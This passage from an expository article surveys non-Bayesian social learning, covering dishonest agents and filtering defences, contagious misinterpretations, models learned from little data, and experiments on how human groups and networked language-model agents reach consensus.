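Suppose 100 agents in a star each toss a coin that lands heads with probability 0.6 under hypothesis A and 0.4 under B, and that A is true. Each coin has a divergence of 0.081. Only the agent at the centre is dishonest. Its centrality is 0.34, so the 99 honest agents together contribute 0.054 per round.

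If the centre only swaps its two models, it contributes 0.027 toward B, and the group still learns the truth. If it also exaggerates, claiming that heads has probability 0.3 under A and 0.7 under B, it contributes 0.057, which is just enough to lead the group to B. If it claims 0.1 and 0.9 instead, it contributes 0.147, and the group typically reaches odds of 1,000 to 1 for B in about 74 rounds.

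A less central liar has to tell a more conspicuous lie. In a ring of 100 agents, a single liar has a centrality of only 0.01. It can still mislead the network, but only by claiming that heads has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ under A. Every toss would then change its log-odds by 40, which its neighbours would almost certainly notice.

### What a liar needs to know

The false coin in the star also misleads the group if B is true, because the problem is symmetric. With other coins, a lie may mislead the group under only one hypothesis. Suppose the liar's coin lands heads with probability 0.9 under A and 0.6 under B, and the liar treats heads as strong evidence for B and tails as equally strong evidence for A. Heads are more likely than tails under both hypotheses, so the liar pushes the group towards B in either case, which misleads the group if A is true but helps it if B is true.

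A better lie is to claim that the probability of heads is 0.36 under A and 0.97 under B. Tails then count three times as much as heads, and the liar's evidence favours the false hypothesis by 0.6 per toss on average, whichever hypothesis is true. Ntemos and colleagues prove that a single dishonest agent with informative data can always find false likelihoods that work under either hypothesis, but it has to know the honest agents' total weighted evidence under each.

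A liar that doesn't know which hypothesis is true can only maximise its average effect over the two cases. Its best strategy is then to assign almost no probability to each observation under the hypothesis that really makes it more likely. For the coin with 0.9 and 0.6, this is the symmetric lie, which backfires when B is true.

Dishonest agents whose own data don't help distinguish hypothesis A from B can't deceive the group both when A is true and when B is true, whatever likelihoods they invent. Their observations have the same distribution in either case, so their false evidence favours the same hypothesis by the same amount on average. If it is strong enough to make the group believe B when A is true, it also supports B when B is true.

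### Discarding extreme reports

In *A New Approach to Distributed Hypothesis Testing and Non-Bayesian Learning*, Mitra, Richards and Sundaram (2019) offer a defence against much stronger opponents. The dishonest agents in their model know the true hypothesis and the whole network, coordinate with one another, and can tell different neighbours different things. The defence requires that no honest agent has more than $f$ dishonest neighbours and that honest agents know $f$.

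The defence modifies the minimum rule, under which a single false report of zero would eliminate the true hypothesis. For each hypothesis, an agent sorts its neighbours' beliefs and discards the $f$ highest and the $f$ lowest. It then takes the lowest of the remaining beliefs and its own private belief, and rescales. An agent with fewer than $2f+1$ neighbours ignores them all and relies on its own data.

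If a dishonest report survives this filter, there are at most $f-1$ other dishonest reports, too few to fill the $f$ discarded places at either end. At least one discarded report at each end is therefore honest, so the surviving dishonest report falls between two honest ones. For example, if $f=1$ and three neighbours report beliefs of 0.000001, 0.4 and 0.5 in the true hypothesis, the agent keeps only 0.4.

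The network must meet a demanding condition called strong robustness. For every pair of hypotheses, any set of agents who cannot tell the two apart from their own data must include at least one agent with $2f+1$ or more neighbours outside the set. Evidence can then reach the uninformed agents one after another. Unless every agent can tell the pair apart, at least $2f+1$ agents must be able to. The three weather stations have only one gauge, so they can't withstand even one liar. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches* (2022) notes that strong robustness plays the same crucial role when agents estimate a quantity instead of choosing among hypotheses.

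When the condition holds, all honest agents learn the truth. The guaranteed speed for rejecting a false hypothesis is the smallest divergence among the honest agents who can reject it, whereas the minimum rule without a filter guarantees the largest.

Mitra and colleagues simulated nine agents and three hypotheses. Only agents 1 to 3 could tell the first two hypotheses apart, and three is the minimum number for $f=1$. From round 20, agent 5, the only liar, always reported 0.1 for the truth and 0.45 for each false hypothesis. Agent 7 did not recover under arithmetic or geometric averaging, but it learned the truth with the filter. The filter also takes less computation than the one in *Defending Non-Bayesian Learning against Adversarial Attacks* (2016), which requires every agent to solve a geometric problem in each round that has no known efficient exact method.

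### How a misreading spreads

An honest agent with wrong models affects the group in the same way as a liar with false ones, so the formula for deception applies to both. That formula is a case of the earlier result that a group settles on the hypothesis with the smallest weighted divergence. In that setting, agents do not pass on their errors of interpretation, but in *Contagious Misinterpretations*, Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides let them do so.

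In one model, agents share their beliefs and their *interpretations*, meaning the likelihoods they assign to observations under each hypothesis. Beliefs and interpretations travel over separate networks, since people may adopt someone's way of reading the evidence without adopting their conclusions. In each round, an agent takes the geometric average of its neighbours' interpretations and of their beliefs, then uses the averaged interpretation to update on its new observation, without ever checking an interpretation against its data.

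Averaging interpretations is DeGroot averaging of the logarithms of likelihood ratios, so all agents come to hold the same interpretation,

$$L^*(\xi\mid\theta)\;\propto\;\prod_j L_j(\xi\mid\theta)^{w(j)}$$

where $L_j$ is agent $j$'s initial interpretation and $w(j)$ is its centrality in the interpretation network. From then on, the group learns as a single agent would who held the interpretation $L^*$ and drew its observations from a mixture of everyone's data, weighted by centrality in the belief network. It becomes certain of the hypothesis that fits this mixture best.

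In one example, two communities judge a vaccine by the share of severe cases that occur among unvaccinated people. In both communities, 70 per cent of people are vaccinated, so the share would be 30 per cent if the vaccine did nothing, and any higher share means that it works. Community 1 expects a share of 70 per cent if the vaccine is effective and 30 per cent if it isn't. Community 2 has a more demanding standard and expects 95 per cent if the vaccine is effective and 20 per cent if it isn't.

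Suppose Community 2 has 0.9 of the influence on interpretations. The gap between the two communities' interpretations, measured in log-ratios, then shrinks by more than half in every round. They soon agree to expect about 94 per cent of severe cases to be unvaccinated if the vaccine is effective, and about 21 per cent if it is ineffective. Under this standard, one vaccinated patient is evidence of about 13 to 1 against the vaccine, and one unvaccinated patient is evidence of only about 4.5 to 1 in its favour. The group will therefore call the vaccine effective only if more than 63 per cent of the severe cases in the pooled data are unvaccinated.

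### When sharing interpretations harms and when it helps

The table shows four versions of the example. In the second, Community 1 expects only 50 per cent from an effective vaccine.

| Unvaccinated share in Communities 1 and 2 | Community 2's influence on interpretations, on beliefs | Share needed to accept the vaccine | Pooled share | Verdict if they share beliefs only | Verdict if they also share interpretations |
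|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30%, 70% | 0.9, 0.625 | 63% | 55% | Effective | Not effective |
| 50%, 95% | 0.9, 0.1 | 62% | 54.5% | Effective | Not effective |
| 60%, 60% | 0.1, 0.9 | 52% | 60% | Not effective | Effective |
| 60%, 60% | 0.9, 0.1 | 63% | 60% | Effective | Not effective |

In the first version, the vaccine works in Community 2 but not in Community 1, so there is no common truth. Community 2 has more influence in both networks, yet the group rejects the vaccine, which Community 2 would have accepted alone. Community 2's strict standard makes Community 1's data count about four times as strongly against the vaccine as they did under Community 1's own standard. Under this strict standard, the group would accept the vaccine only if Community 2 had more than 82.6% of the influence on beliefs.

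The vaccine works in both communities in the other three versions. In the second, each community's expectation of an effective vaccine matches its own data exactly. Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides prove that sharing interpretations cannot help in such a case, because agents who share only beliefs already learn the truth if anyone can. Sharing interpretations is generally harmless if all agents' data have the same distribution. If the distributions differ, no single interpretation fits them all, and the misfit can be large enough for the group to reject the truth.

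In the last two versions, both communities see the same data on a vaccine that prevents about 71 per cent of severe disease, but only Community 1 interprets them correctly. If the communities share only beliefs, the one with more influence on beliefs determines the group's verdict. If they also share interpretations, the one with more influence on interpretations determines it, and the belief network has no effect. Sharing interpretations changes the verdict from wrong to right in the third version and from right to wrong in the fourth.

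In general, a rescue is possible for some pair of networks if one agent misreads its own data and another would read them correctly. Corruption is possible if one agent reads its own data correctly and another would misread them.

A group can become certain even when its shared interpretation is wrong. In the first version, the group rejects the vaccine about ten times as fast as it would accept it without sharing interpretations. *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (2025) describes a possible warning sign, beliefs that never settle on one hypothesis, for a single agent using a particular non-Bayesian rule. That sign is missing here because everyone's beliefs settle.

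A simple check of the data would expose the problem, because Community 2 becomes certain of a hypothesis that predicts 21 per cent while it keeps observing 70 per cent. Rodríguez Farrés and Cerquides acknowledge that people in this situation might revise their standards, which might correct some misreadings. Their results describe how far a misreading can spread when nobody revises their standards.

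### Likelihoods learned from too little data

Agents may also get their likelihoods wrong because they had few examples to learn from. Uribe, Hare and colleagues (2019), in *Non-Bayesian Social Learning with Uncertain Models over Time-Varying Directed Graphs*, compare this to rolling several labelled dice a few times each and then identifying an unlabelled one. They prove that an agent who treats its estimates as exact can reject the true hypothesis with positive probability, however long it observes.

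Suppose coin A is fair and coin B lands heads 80 per cent of the time. In training, an agent sees 8 heads in 10 tosses of B and, after adding one imaginary head and one imaginary tail, estimates its probability of heads at 0.75. The agent tosses A only four times. With probability 1/8 all four land the same way, which gives an estimate of 5/6 or 1/6. If the agent must then identify an unlabelled coin that is A, the log-odds for B grow by 0.15 per toss on average, so the agent becomes more confident in the wrong coin as it sees more tosses.

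Hare, Uribe and colleagues (2019), in *Non-Bayesian Social Learning with Uncertain Models*, propose a rule that takes account of how much training data an agent has. It judges each hypothesis separately, by comparing how well the training data for that hypothesis predict the new observations with how well an agent without any training data would predict them. For a coin with $r$ heads in $R$ training tosses, this ratio tends to

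$$(R+1)\binom{R}{r}\,p^{r}(1-p)^{R-r}$$

where $p$ is the unlabelled coin's true probability of heads. Values well above one support the hypothesis, values well below one count against it, and values near one leave the question open. In the example the ratios are 0.31 for A and 0.48 for B. An agent who accepts a hypothesis only above 10 and rejects it only below 0.1 remains unsure about both, which is reasonable given so little training.

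More tosses of the unlabelled coin can't resolve the agent's uncertainty, but more training can. With 16 heads in 20 training tosses of B, B's ratio falls to 0.097 and the agent rejects it. Accepting A takes more data, since even 200 training tosses with exactly 100 heads raise A's ratio only to about 11.

In a network, agents who combine these ratios by geometric averaging all end up with the geometric mean of the group's ratios. An agent without training data has a ratio of one, so it can't rule out a hypothesis, but it does dilute the others' evidence. If one agent in a group of ten has a ratio of 0.001 and the rest have no training data, everyone settles at about 0.5. Agents who know the size of the group can undo the dilution by raising the result to the tenth power. *Non-Bayesian Social Learning with Gaussian Uncertain Models* (Hare, Uribe and colleagues, 2019) extends the approach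 to normally distributed data.

### The causes compared

The table includes wrong convergence from partial sharing, which needs neither a liar nor a wrong model.

| Cause of the error | What agents share | Who is at fault | Do more observations help? | What would correct it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False likelihoods | Full beliefs | Dishonest agents who are central or exaggerate enough | No, the group grows more certain of the falsehood | Filtering extreme reports, if the network has enough links and informed agents |
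| Private misreading | Full beliefs | Honest agents with wrong models | No | Better models, or less weight for those agents |
| Shared misreading | Full beliefs and interpretations | Agents with influence on interpretations, even if they read their own data correctly | No | Checking interpretations against data, or more influence for agents who read the group's data correctly |
| Too little training data | Full beliefs | Nobody, but agents treat rough estimates as exact | No, only more training data do | Ratios that allow for uncertainty, or more training |
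| Partial sharing with the even split | Belief in one hypothesis | Nobody, since the rule discards evidence | No | Full sharing, or filling the gaps from memory |

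## Tests with people and with AI agents

The theorems assume that agents follow a particular rule, and only experiments can show whether people or language models follow it. Most experiments give each participant one piece of evidence at the start, or none. They therefore test DeGroot's repeated averaging rather than the theorems about agents who keep receiving new evidence.

### Villagers in India and students in Mexico

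Chandrasekhar, Larreguy and Xandri (2020), in *Testing Models of Social Learning on Networks*, asked whether people reason like Bayesians or follow the majority of those around them. They put 665 villagers in the Indian state of Karnataka and 350 students at a leading university in Mexico City into networks of seven. One of two bags held five yellow balls and two blue ones, and the other held the reverse. The researchers picked a bag at random, showed each participant one ball from it, and asked which bag it was. In later rounds, participants saw their neighbours' earlier guesses and guessed again. Games lasted six rounds on average.

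The two ways of learning lead to different results in a *clan*, a set of people who each have at least as many links inside the set as outside it. Suppose three people are all linked to one another and each also has two outside friends. If the three agree on the wrong bag, each counts three guesses for it, including their own, and at most two against. Someone who follows the majority will never change their mind, but a Bayesian may realise that the guesses within the clan repeat the same information.

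Chandrasekhar and colleagues looked at cases where a clan had agreed on a wrong guess that Bayesians would have changed. The Indian clans kept the wrong guess in 94.6 per cent of 74 cases, and the Mexican clans in 30.3 per cent of 33. The best fit to all the guesses had 10 per cent Bayesians in India and 50 per cent in Mexico, with standard errors of 13 and 18 percentage points. Carelessness doesn't explain the difference, because both populations made mistakes about 13 per cent of the time in the round where the two theories predict the same guess.

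Clans get stuck because people exchange only yes-or-no guesses. Chandrasekhar and colleagues proved that agents who average beliefs and can report exact numbers find the truth in large networks where nobody has more than a fixed number of links. They also simulated majority-following on 75 real village networks, with initial signals that were right 60 per cent of the time. On average, 20 to 25 per cent of the simulated villagers got stuck on the wrong answer.

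### New evidence in every round

*Learning Through Imitation* (Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues, 2026) reports the human experiment closest to the streaming theorems. Each of the 606 participants guessed 20 times whether an urn held six red and four green balls or the reverse, and saw a new ball after every guess. Some saw only their own balls. Others, in groups of four or eight, also saw the group's past guesses, all of its balls, or both.

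In the last round, a Bayesian would be right 81 per cent of the time after seeing only their own balls, about 90 per cent after also seeing seven others' guesses, and more than 99 per cent after seeing all the balls. Participants did worse than these benchmarks when the balls were public, but those who saw their own balls and the others' guesses were right significantly more often than those who saw only their own balls. Groups of eight did no better than groups of four in this condition.

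Seeing other people's guesses helped even when everyone could see all the balls and the guesses therefore contained no new information. Correct guesses rose by about 5 per cent and agreement by about 10 per cent. In the theory, counting the same evidence twice does harm, but these participants also miscounted balls, and the majority's guess corrected some of their mistakes. The gain was largest when the numbers of each colour were close. Participants then chose the majority colour 79 per cent of the time if they saw others' guesses and 73 per cent if they didn't.

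Agranov and colleagues reproduced their main findings with a simple model in which people respond, with some noise, to a weighted sum of the balls and the others' guesses. This is much like geometric averaging, where log-odds add up. Even with fixed weights, other people's guesses matter most when one's own evidence is nearly balanced. The benefit of seeing others' guesses may depend on group size, however. Agranov and colleagues cite a similar experiment with pairs, by Evdokimov and Garfagnini, that found no significant gain from seeing the other person's guesses.

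### Estimates with and without a central person

In *The Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds*, Becker, Brackbill and Centola (2017) randomly assigned participants to a network with a central person, a network without one, or a control group. Participants estimated quantities such as the calories in a meal. Group estimates became more accurate in the decentralized networks and less accurate in the centralized ones, according to Northwestern University's *How does network structure influence the wisdom of crowds?*

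DeGroot's model explains only part of this. If everyone is equally central and the weights are fixed, the group's average estimate cannot change. The average can improve if people with better first estimates revise them less, because this gives them more weight.

Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, calls centralization the key network property for the wisdom of crowds. Almaatouq et al. (2020), in *When social influence promotes the wisdom of crowds*, reanalysed four datasets with 4,002 participants and concluded that network structure alone does not determine whether influence helps. Averaging leads to the same conclusion, because a central person makes the result depend on one individual's error, which can make the group more or less accurate. For example, if the central person has a third of the influence and the others overestimate a meal by 60 calories on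 average, the group is exactly right when the central person underestimates it by 120, but 80 too high when the central person overestimates it by 120.

In the laboratory study *Networked crowds answer tricky questions poorly*, group accuracy also depended strongly on whether a question tended to attract confident wrong answers. Most of the learning came from participants who admitted they were undecided. Geometric averaging favours firm opinions, so it is also vulnerable to confident wrong answers.

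### Language models that already have an opinion

*Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models* (Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues, 2026) tested DeGroot's model on groups of 20 agents running Gemini 2.0 Flash. The agents discussed topics such as bitcoin, veganism and remote work for 80 rounds. Each agent's prompt set its starting opinion and how much weight it should put on its own view (60 or 80 per cent) and on its neighbours' views. A second model, gpt-5-nano, scored each message for or against the topic.

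The agents nearly always came to agree. The standard deviation of their final opinions averaged 0.083 on a scale from 0 to 1, and disagreement halved about as fast as the second-largest eigenvalue of the weight matrix predicts. But they did not settle on the centrality-weighted average of their starting opinions that DeGroot's model predicts. The model was right about whether a group would end up for, neutral or against in only 32 per cent of cases, no better than chance. Groups that started mostly in favour of bitcoin could turn against it, while groups discussing veganism drifted towards approval.

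A small bias in every agent could produce both results. Suppose that in each round every agent averages as instructed and then moves 5 per cent of the way towards an opinion the model is biased towards. This has the same effect as adding a stubborn agent who holds that opinion and gets 5 per cent of everyone's weight. After 80 rounds, the starting opinions have less than 2 per cent of the weight. If the second eigenvalue is 0.7, disagreement is multiplied by 0.665 in each round instead of 0.7, which would be hard to notice.

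*Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) measured this drift directly in eight open models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. The study inferred each model's belief in a claim from the probabilities the model gave to possible numerical answers, told the model a peer's belief, and measured its belief again. If a model averaged the two beliefs, its new belief would fall between them. When the two beliefs differed by at least 0.30, between 5 and 24 per cent of updates, depending on the model, moved away from the peer's belief.

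Dhayalkar then ran groups of 12 agents for eight rounds on complete, ring, star and small-world networks. These are the average final beliefs in two false claims for five of the models:

| Model | Final belief in the false claims |
|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.79 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.73 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.47 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.14 |

Final belief in false claims differed by up to 0.82 between models, but by at most 0.11 between networks for the same model. In simulations of 10,000 agents that used update rules fitted to each model, groups based on four of the eight models mostly came to believe false claims. This happened in 83 per cent of runs for Qwen2.5-7B and 88 per cent for Gemma-3-4B.

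The paper's title is too broad. The agents in each group were copies of one model and had no private evidence, so they had no separate information to combine through the network. The theorems on learning don't apply to such a group, because its agents all know the same things about a claim and never learn more.

### Confident hubs and stubborn minorities

The network matters much more when agents hold different pieces of evidence. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Social Networks of LLM Agents*, gave each of 24 Qwen2.5-7B agents a different clue to a problem and put a confidently wrong agent at the hub. Group accuracy was about 0.10 when each agent read only the few most prominent sources, and 0.64 higher when agents read widely. A rule that gave overexposed sources less weight raised accuracy from 0.10 to 0.61 during the discussion, even though agents still read narrowly. Accuracy did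 not collapse without the wrong agent at the hub.

Larger groups were no better protected, which is consistent with Golub and Jackson's condition that the largest centrality must shrink to zero as a group grows. However, the researchers' software decided which messages each agent saw, so the experiment shows the effect of giving one source too much attention, but not that language models do so by themselves.

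In a separate test, the agents received noisy signals about an unknown number, and their group estimate followed the influence-weighted average fairly well, with a slope of 0.88 and an $R^2$ of 0.74. Averaging probably works better here than in the bitcoin discussions because a model has no prior opinion about an arbitrary number. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, also found that averaging describes groups of language models closely if agents keep some attachment to their first opinion. In such groups, a stubborn agent has the most influence at the hub of a star network and the least at its edge.

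*Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) measures how many stubborn agents it takes to overturn a convention. The simulated networks had 1,000 to 100,000 agents, with behaviour taken from Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o, QwQ-32B and Phi-4. Pairs of agents tried to choose the same one of two words. On the most uneven network, the stubborn minority had to make up 3 per cent of the population if it occupied the hubs, 16 per cent if placed at random and 35 per cent if it occupied the least connected positions. Agreement took up to twelve times as long on sparse networks, but the network seldom changed which word won. In 40 of the 42 combinations of model and word pair that always reached agreement, the same word won most runs on every network.

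DeGroot's model has no such threshold, since even one stubborn agent eventually brings everybody to its own belief. Dhayalkar's simulations also contradict that prediction. With 10 per cent of agents fixed at a belief of 0.95, ordinary averaging with one random neighbour per round would move the others almost four fifths of the way to 0.95 in 30 rounds. The fitted rules moved the group's mean by at most 0.15. The stubborn agents mostly prevented agreement. For Qwen2.5-3B, the share of runs that reached agreement fell from 91 to 17 per cent.

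### Evidence that no agent holds alone

The weather stations example closely resembles *hidden profile* tasks, where each member of a group holds different facts and only the combined facts point to the right answer. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) turns this design into HiddenBench, a test for language models. A task is suitable if a single agent with all the facts solves it at least 80 per cent of the time and agents with only their own facts solve it at most 20 per cent of the time.

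Li, Naito and Shirado developed HiddenBench, a set of 65 tasks, and tested 15 models from four families on it. According to *Consilience* (2026), groups that held enough evidence between them still settled on wrong answers, and larger models were not reliably better at combining it. Human groups have the same problem. In a 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod, cited by *Consilience*, groups spent much more time on facts that everyone knew than on facts that only one member had. In the theorems, agents report a belief that already includes all their evidence, so they cannot leave any of it out.

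*From Solo to Social Learning* (2026) gives language models a continuing stream of evidence. Agents running Qwen3-14B, Ministral-3-14B or GPT-OSS-20B repeatedly chose among options with unknown payoffs and could watch their peers. A conventional algorithm in the same environment earned about 26 points more over 100 rounds when it could watch peers, so the peers' choices contained useful information, but the language models did not benefit from it. GPT-OSS agents that watched others earned about half as much reward per token of text as those that worked alone.

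None of the 2026 experiments used one of the strongest models available at the time. Dhayalkar warns that results from models with at most 9 billion parameters may not hold for far larger ones.

### Which assumptions the experiments meet

| Experiment | New evidence each round | Known likelihoods | Weights | Beliefs stated as numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Villagers and students, one ball each | No | Yes | Links fixed, weights up to each person | No, yes-or-no guesses |
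| Groups with a new ball every round | Yes | Yes | Up to each person | No, yes-or-no guesses |
| Calorie estimates | No | No | Links fixed, weights up to each person | Estimates, not probabilities |
| Gemini agents discussing opinions | No evidence at all | No | Fixed by the prompt | No, a second model scored the text |
| Small open models judging claims | No evidence at all | No | Links fixed, weights vary with beliefs and wording | Yes |
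| Qwen agents with one clue each | No | No | Set by the software | No, answers to a problem |

Unlike the balls, which are independent by design, copies of one language model share whatever errors they learned in training.

None of these experiments tests partial sharing. The urn games have only two hypotheses, so partial sharing would be the same as full sharing. A test would need at least three urns and participants who report their belief about only one. The running example would suit such a test because the simple rule and the memory-aware rule predict opposite conclusions about B.

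None of them tests the theorems on one-way networks either. The stubborn agents never learn, unlike the sending groups in those theorems. A direct test would need two groups that keep receiving evidence for different hypotheses, and followers who hear from both. The followers' beliefs should then stay split between the two hypotheses under arithmetic averaging and settle on one under geometric averaging.
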